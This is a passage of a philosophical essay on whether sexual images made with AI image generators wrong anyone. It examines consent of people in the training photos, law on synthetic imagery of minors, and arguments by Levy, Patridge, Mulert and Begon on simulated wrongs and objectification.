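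Somebody probably looks like the woman on the beach by chance. Benn discusses a similar case in which one identical twin appears in pornography and the other objects. The objecting twin has a reasonable complaint, since people may take her for the performer, but the performer can reply that nobody photographed her sister. The stranger is in much the same position. If the man learns about her, he has a good reason not to publish the picture. But he hasn't depicted her, because the resemblance is accidental, like the resemblance to Churchill in the line Putnam's ant traced in the sand.

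### The people whose photographs went into it

Rini and Cohen point out that when a deepfake joins an actress's face to a performer's body, the resulting figure cannot have a definite will. She may seem to want what is happening, but her apparent wishes belong to neither the actress nor the performer. Her maker decides them, as a novelist decides a character's, so she can never refuse.

The depicted figure's inability to refuse can't alone be what is wrong with such videos, because no fictional character can refuse anything. D. H. Lawrence decided what Connie wanted in *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and he did not wrong her by failing to ask. The composite is objectionable because it was made from photographs of two real women, and neither of them agreed. If someone blurred the result until nobody could recognise either woman, Benn would say that both still had a claim, though a weaker one, because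 the picture would still be made from their photographs.

The picture of the woman on the beach has no such obvious sources. When a company trains an image generator, each training picture slightly changes the numbers the program later uses to make new ones. Millions of photographs of real people therefore influenced the beach picture, but a picture made this way normally contains no recognisable piece of any of them.

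Benn acknowledges the difficulty in a note. If the chain between a photograph and the final image never breaks, everyone whose pictures trained a generator could object whenever anybody used it to make pornography. But the chain may well break, since even a single pixel seemed too little to require consent. If the beach picture has a million pixels and 100 million training photographs influenced it equally, each photograph's share would be a hundredth of a pixel. Influence does not divide so neatly, but the calculation gives an idea of how weak the connection is.

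Stealing a penny from each of 100 million bank accounts is a serious theft because the pennies belong to the account holders. To argue that tiny contributions to a generated picture add up in the same way, we would first have to show that people have a similar claim to whatever a generator learns from their pictures. If they did, the man would need 100 million permissions, and one refusal would make his picture wrong. A painter who learned anatomy from hundreds of life models would also need permission from all of them before painting an imaginary nude.

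The people in the photographs may have a better complaint about the training. Benn imagines someone who leaves a handprint in the wet paint on a fence and is understandably horrified to discover later that a racist terrorist group has adopted it as a symbol. Likewise, a woman may not want her holiday photographs to help strangers make pornography, and she can reasonably say that the company should have asked her or left them out. But her complaint is about having contributed to something she dislikes, not about being treated as a sexual object, and she might object just as strongly if the generator made political propaganda.

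Some people pictured in training data have a much more serious complaint. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a 2023 study found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The victims have a complaint against anyone who knowingly copies or uses the records of their abuse, even if the generator never produces a sexual image.

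### The law on synthetic imagery of minors

American courts have treated sexual imagery of minors differently depending on whether a real child was involved. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on such imagery, partly because making it required the sexual exploitation of children. Congress extended the federal ban to computer-made imagery in 1996. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down provisions that covered imagery with no real child in it. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) quotes the Court's reasoning that such material "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

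Even after the decision, federal law prohibits doctored sexual images of an identifiable child, and governments may ban obscene material whether or not it shows a real person. In 2003, Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which again made synthetic imagery illegal. Patridge (2013) notes in *Pornography, Ethics, and Video Games* that the Act's defenders argued that the imagery harms real children.

Several other jurisdictions ban creating or possessing synthetic sexual imagery of minors, even if no real child was harmed and nobody shares it. British law on indecent images of children covers entirely computer-generated images that appear to be photographs.

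The Court's reasoning in 2002 is less convincing when a developer has trained an image generator on records of real abuse, because the output then depends partly on crimes that had victims. But legislators can forbid such imagery without identifying a victim of each image, so a ban does not settle whether every image it covers wrongs someone.

### Women as a group

Levy (2002), in *Virtual child pornography*, responded to the Supreme Court's ruling. Levy found the evidence that synthetic imagery leads to the abuse of real children inconclusive at best, but argued that it harms other people. As Patridge restates the argument, it goes roughly like this:

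1. Sexual imagery of minors presents inequality as sexually attractive.
2. In a sexist society, people already treat women as sexually unequal to men, and this helps to oppress them.
3. Imagery that makes inequality attractive encourages people to think that inequality is as it should be.
4. Such imagery therefore contributes to the subordination of women, even if it shows nobody real.

This argument is close to Eaton's about pornography with real performers, and it needs the same sort of evidence. It applies only to pictures that eroticise inequality, which a picture of a woman on a beach need not do. A single picture that a man keeps to himself can also have very little influence on what anyone else finds attractive.

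Patridge thinks Levy may well be right about the harm, but that it is the wrong kind of reason for objecting to synthetic imagery of minors. People object to such imagery because it represents children, and Levy's explanation is about women. This criticism would not apply to a generated picture of a woman who enjoys being overruled, because the picture would represent a member of the group it helps to subordinate.

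Patridge's own explanation, in *The Incorrigible Social Meaning of Video Game Imagery* (2011), does not depend on harm. Patridge argues that a society's history makes the meaning of some images very hard to change. Racist Americans have long used pictures of black people eating watermelon to demean them. A cartoon of Barack Obama eating watermelon is therefore an insult in the United States, and an artist who says he meant it as a compliment has at best been negligent. The same drawing might be harmless in another country, and an American could perhaps use it to mock racists.

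The cartoon would still be insulting if it showed an invented black man. Patridge adds that it would even insult Obama, since he belongs to the group it targets. If this is right, an image can be about real people without depicting any of them.

Patridge's main example is *Custer's Revenge*, a video game from 1982. The player steers General Custer through a hail of arrows towards a Native American woman tied to a pole, and the reward for reaching her is a depiction of rape. Suppose a friend enjoys the game and says that it is only a game. Patridge accepts that he may not be racist or sexist, since people can enjoy a game about the Mafia without approving of organised crime. He may also know how often men rape Native American women. Patridge argues that he lacks sensitivity and sympathy because he does not see this as a reason not to enjoy the game. The criticism does not apply to most shooting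 games, because killing aliens or spies has no similar connection to real oppression.

The beach picture also seems to escape criticism, since painters and lovers have made pictures of naked women for many reasons. But the man might instead ask for a picture of the scene from the office film in which the secretary turns out to enjoy being overruled. The figures are imaginary, but people use the same idea against real women. On Patridge's view, the man should not enjoy the picture, even if he never shows it to anyone. Patridge says much the same about someone who is amused by a racist comedian while watching television alone.

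Zheng and Stear think that such imaginings help to maintain oppression, whereas Patridge locates the fault in the person's response. Patridge's view makes it easier to criticise a man who keeps his picture secret, but harder to say that he wrongs anybody, because insensitivity is primarily a defect of character. However, Patridge also says that people like the friend flout a requirement of solidarity with the victims of oppression. If we owe those victims solidarity, perhaps women in general can complain about the secretary picture.

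### Simulating a wrong

Mulert (2026) asks a similar question about sex robots that simulate refusal or a lack of consent. Mulert assumes the robots have no feelings and says they can no more withhold consent than a sock can. Yet many people would think it wrong to use such a robot to simulate rape, even if the user lived and died alone on a desert island.

*No Mercy*, a video game that simulated rape, appeared on the platform Steam in March 2025, and Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom banned it. Its makers defended it by asking whether we should also condemn couples who act out such scenes at home. The comparison is awkward for anyone who explains the difference by consent, because when a man plays alone or uses a robot, everyone able to consent has done so, just as the couple have.

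Mulert answers roughly as follows:

1. Simulating a wrong expresses disrespect for the real people who suffer it, so there is something wrong with it unless the context removes the disrespect. (Mulert takes this idea from the philosopher John Tillson, but adds the qualification about context.)
2. The context removes the disrespect if it affirms the values that the simulated act would violate. A couple who discuss their limits and agree on a safe word respect each other's sexual autonomy while they pretend to violate it.
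3. Such a context requires another person to respect. A man with a robot has nobody there to respect.
4. The disrespect in his simulation therefore remains.

The second step explains some other cases well. Students may act out cruelty in an anti-bullying workshop because the workshop exists to encourage kindness. A couple should not act out the rape of a real woman whose case was in the news, because their agreement shows respect for each other but not for her.

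The first step seems too broad, since committing murder in a video game does not obviously disrespect murder victims. Mulert accepts that not all simulations are disrespectful in the same way, but Patridge gives a clearer reason for treating some differently, namely their connection to real oppression.

The third step is also doubtful. Mulert considers a robot that pretends to negotiate limits before the simulation starts, and replies that the user would only be pretending to respect it. This raises the question of why pretending to rape a robot shows real disrespect for women. Mulert compares two people alone in their rooms. One burns an LGBTQ+ flag, which clearly expresses disrespect for LGBTQ+ people, while the other raises one, which may express solidarity but does not show them real respect in the same way. But solidarity with absent people seems to be one way of respecting them. A novelist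 who depicts a rape in order to condemn it also shows real respect for victims, even if she writes alone.

A man who makes a picture with a generator is somewhere between the robot's user and the viewer of a film, because he decides what happens but doesn't act it out. Mulert sets aside the viewing of depictions. It would also be strange to say that showing a wrong always expresses disrespect, since fiction constantly shows people doing wrong. In any case, the woman on the beach is not refusing anything, so the man who asked for her picture has not simulated a wrong. Mulert's argument therefore gives no reason to condemn him.

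### Wanting the picture or wanting the real thing

Mulert also discusses the philosopher Garry Young, who distinguishes between enjoying a simulation as a simulation and enjoying it as a substitute for the real thing. Young thinks a simulation of rape may be acceptable if someone enjoys it only as a simulation. Mulert replies that the disrespect remains whatever the person enjoys about it. But the distinction matters for what we should think of the person.

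Begon, in *Sexual Perversion*, uses a similar distinction to explain how a desire can be wrong even if nobody suffers. People have often used the word "perverted" to condemn homosexuality and other harmless tastes. Begon would reserve it for desires and practices that fail to respect another person's autonomy, such as the desire to have sex with someone whether or not she wants it. She thinks such a desire is wrong even if it is never acted on. She sees no such problem with masturbation or a sexual interest in objects, because objects have no autonomy to violate.

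In one of Begon's examples, a man wants to rape but fears punishment. He finds a partner who agrees to act out a rape, and he imagines that it is real. Begon thinks that the man has not committed rape but that his desire is as objectionable as a rapist's. Most people who act out such scenes are different, because they want to pretend.

The same applies to generated pictures. If a man who generates a sexual picture wants only to look at it, he has a sexual interest in an object, which Begon thinks is presumably fine. If he wants to force himself on a real woman and settles for a picture of a woman resisting, his desire is wrong, but not because of the picture.

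The test for whether someone endorses a fantasy also applies to pictures. If someone would think it acceptable to do to a real woman what the picture shows, regardless of what she wanted, he endorses it and does something wrong on Director's principle. But he does not wrong the woman in the picture, because she does not exist.

Begon allows that sex can be wrong in other ways. Two people who wear blackface or play concentration camp guard and prisoner during sex may respect each other's wishes completely. She suggests that this could still be wrong because it is deeply offensive, and compares it to prejudiced behaviour that makes it harder for some groups to be treated as equals. A picture of an imaginary person could be wrong in the same way, though again nobody in the picture would have a complaint.

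### Whether there is anyone to objectify

Rini and Cohen quote Andrea Dworkin's definition, on which objectification occurs when "a human being, through social means, is made less than human". The woman on the beach was never a human being, so nobody can make her less than human. The man treats a picture as a thing for sexual use. Because a picture is a thing, he is not mistaken about what it is and does not deny it anything it is owed.

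A man who enjoys looking at the woman in a synthetic image as a sexual object is not necessarily objectifying anybody, because a picture can show a woman without showing any actual woman. The figure on the door of a women's lavatory, for example, stands for women in general, although nobody posed for it.

Someone can use an imaginary figure to present women in general as things for sexual use. Suppose a man asks an image generator for rows of identical naked women with price tags round their necks, and means the picture as a fair comment on what women are for. The picture shows no real woman, but he has endorsed treating real women as objects men can buy, so it makes sense to say he objectifies women. If an artist generated the same picture to attack prostitution, she would not be objectifying anyone.

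The beach picture need not present women in general in any particular way. If every sexual picture of a woman did, a woman who sells naked pictures of herself on OnlyFans would be objectifying every other woman. If the man only enjoys the picture, and would never think a real woman was there for his use, he has objectified nobody.
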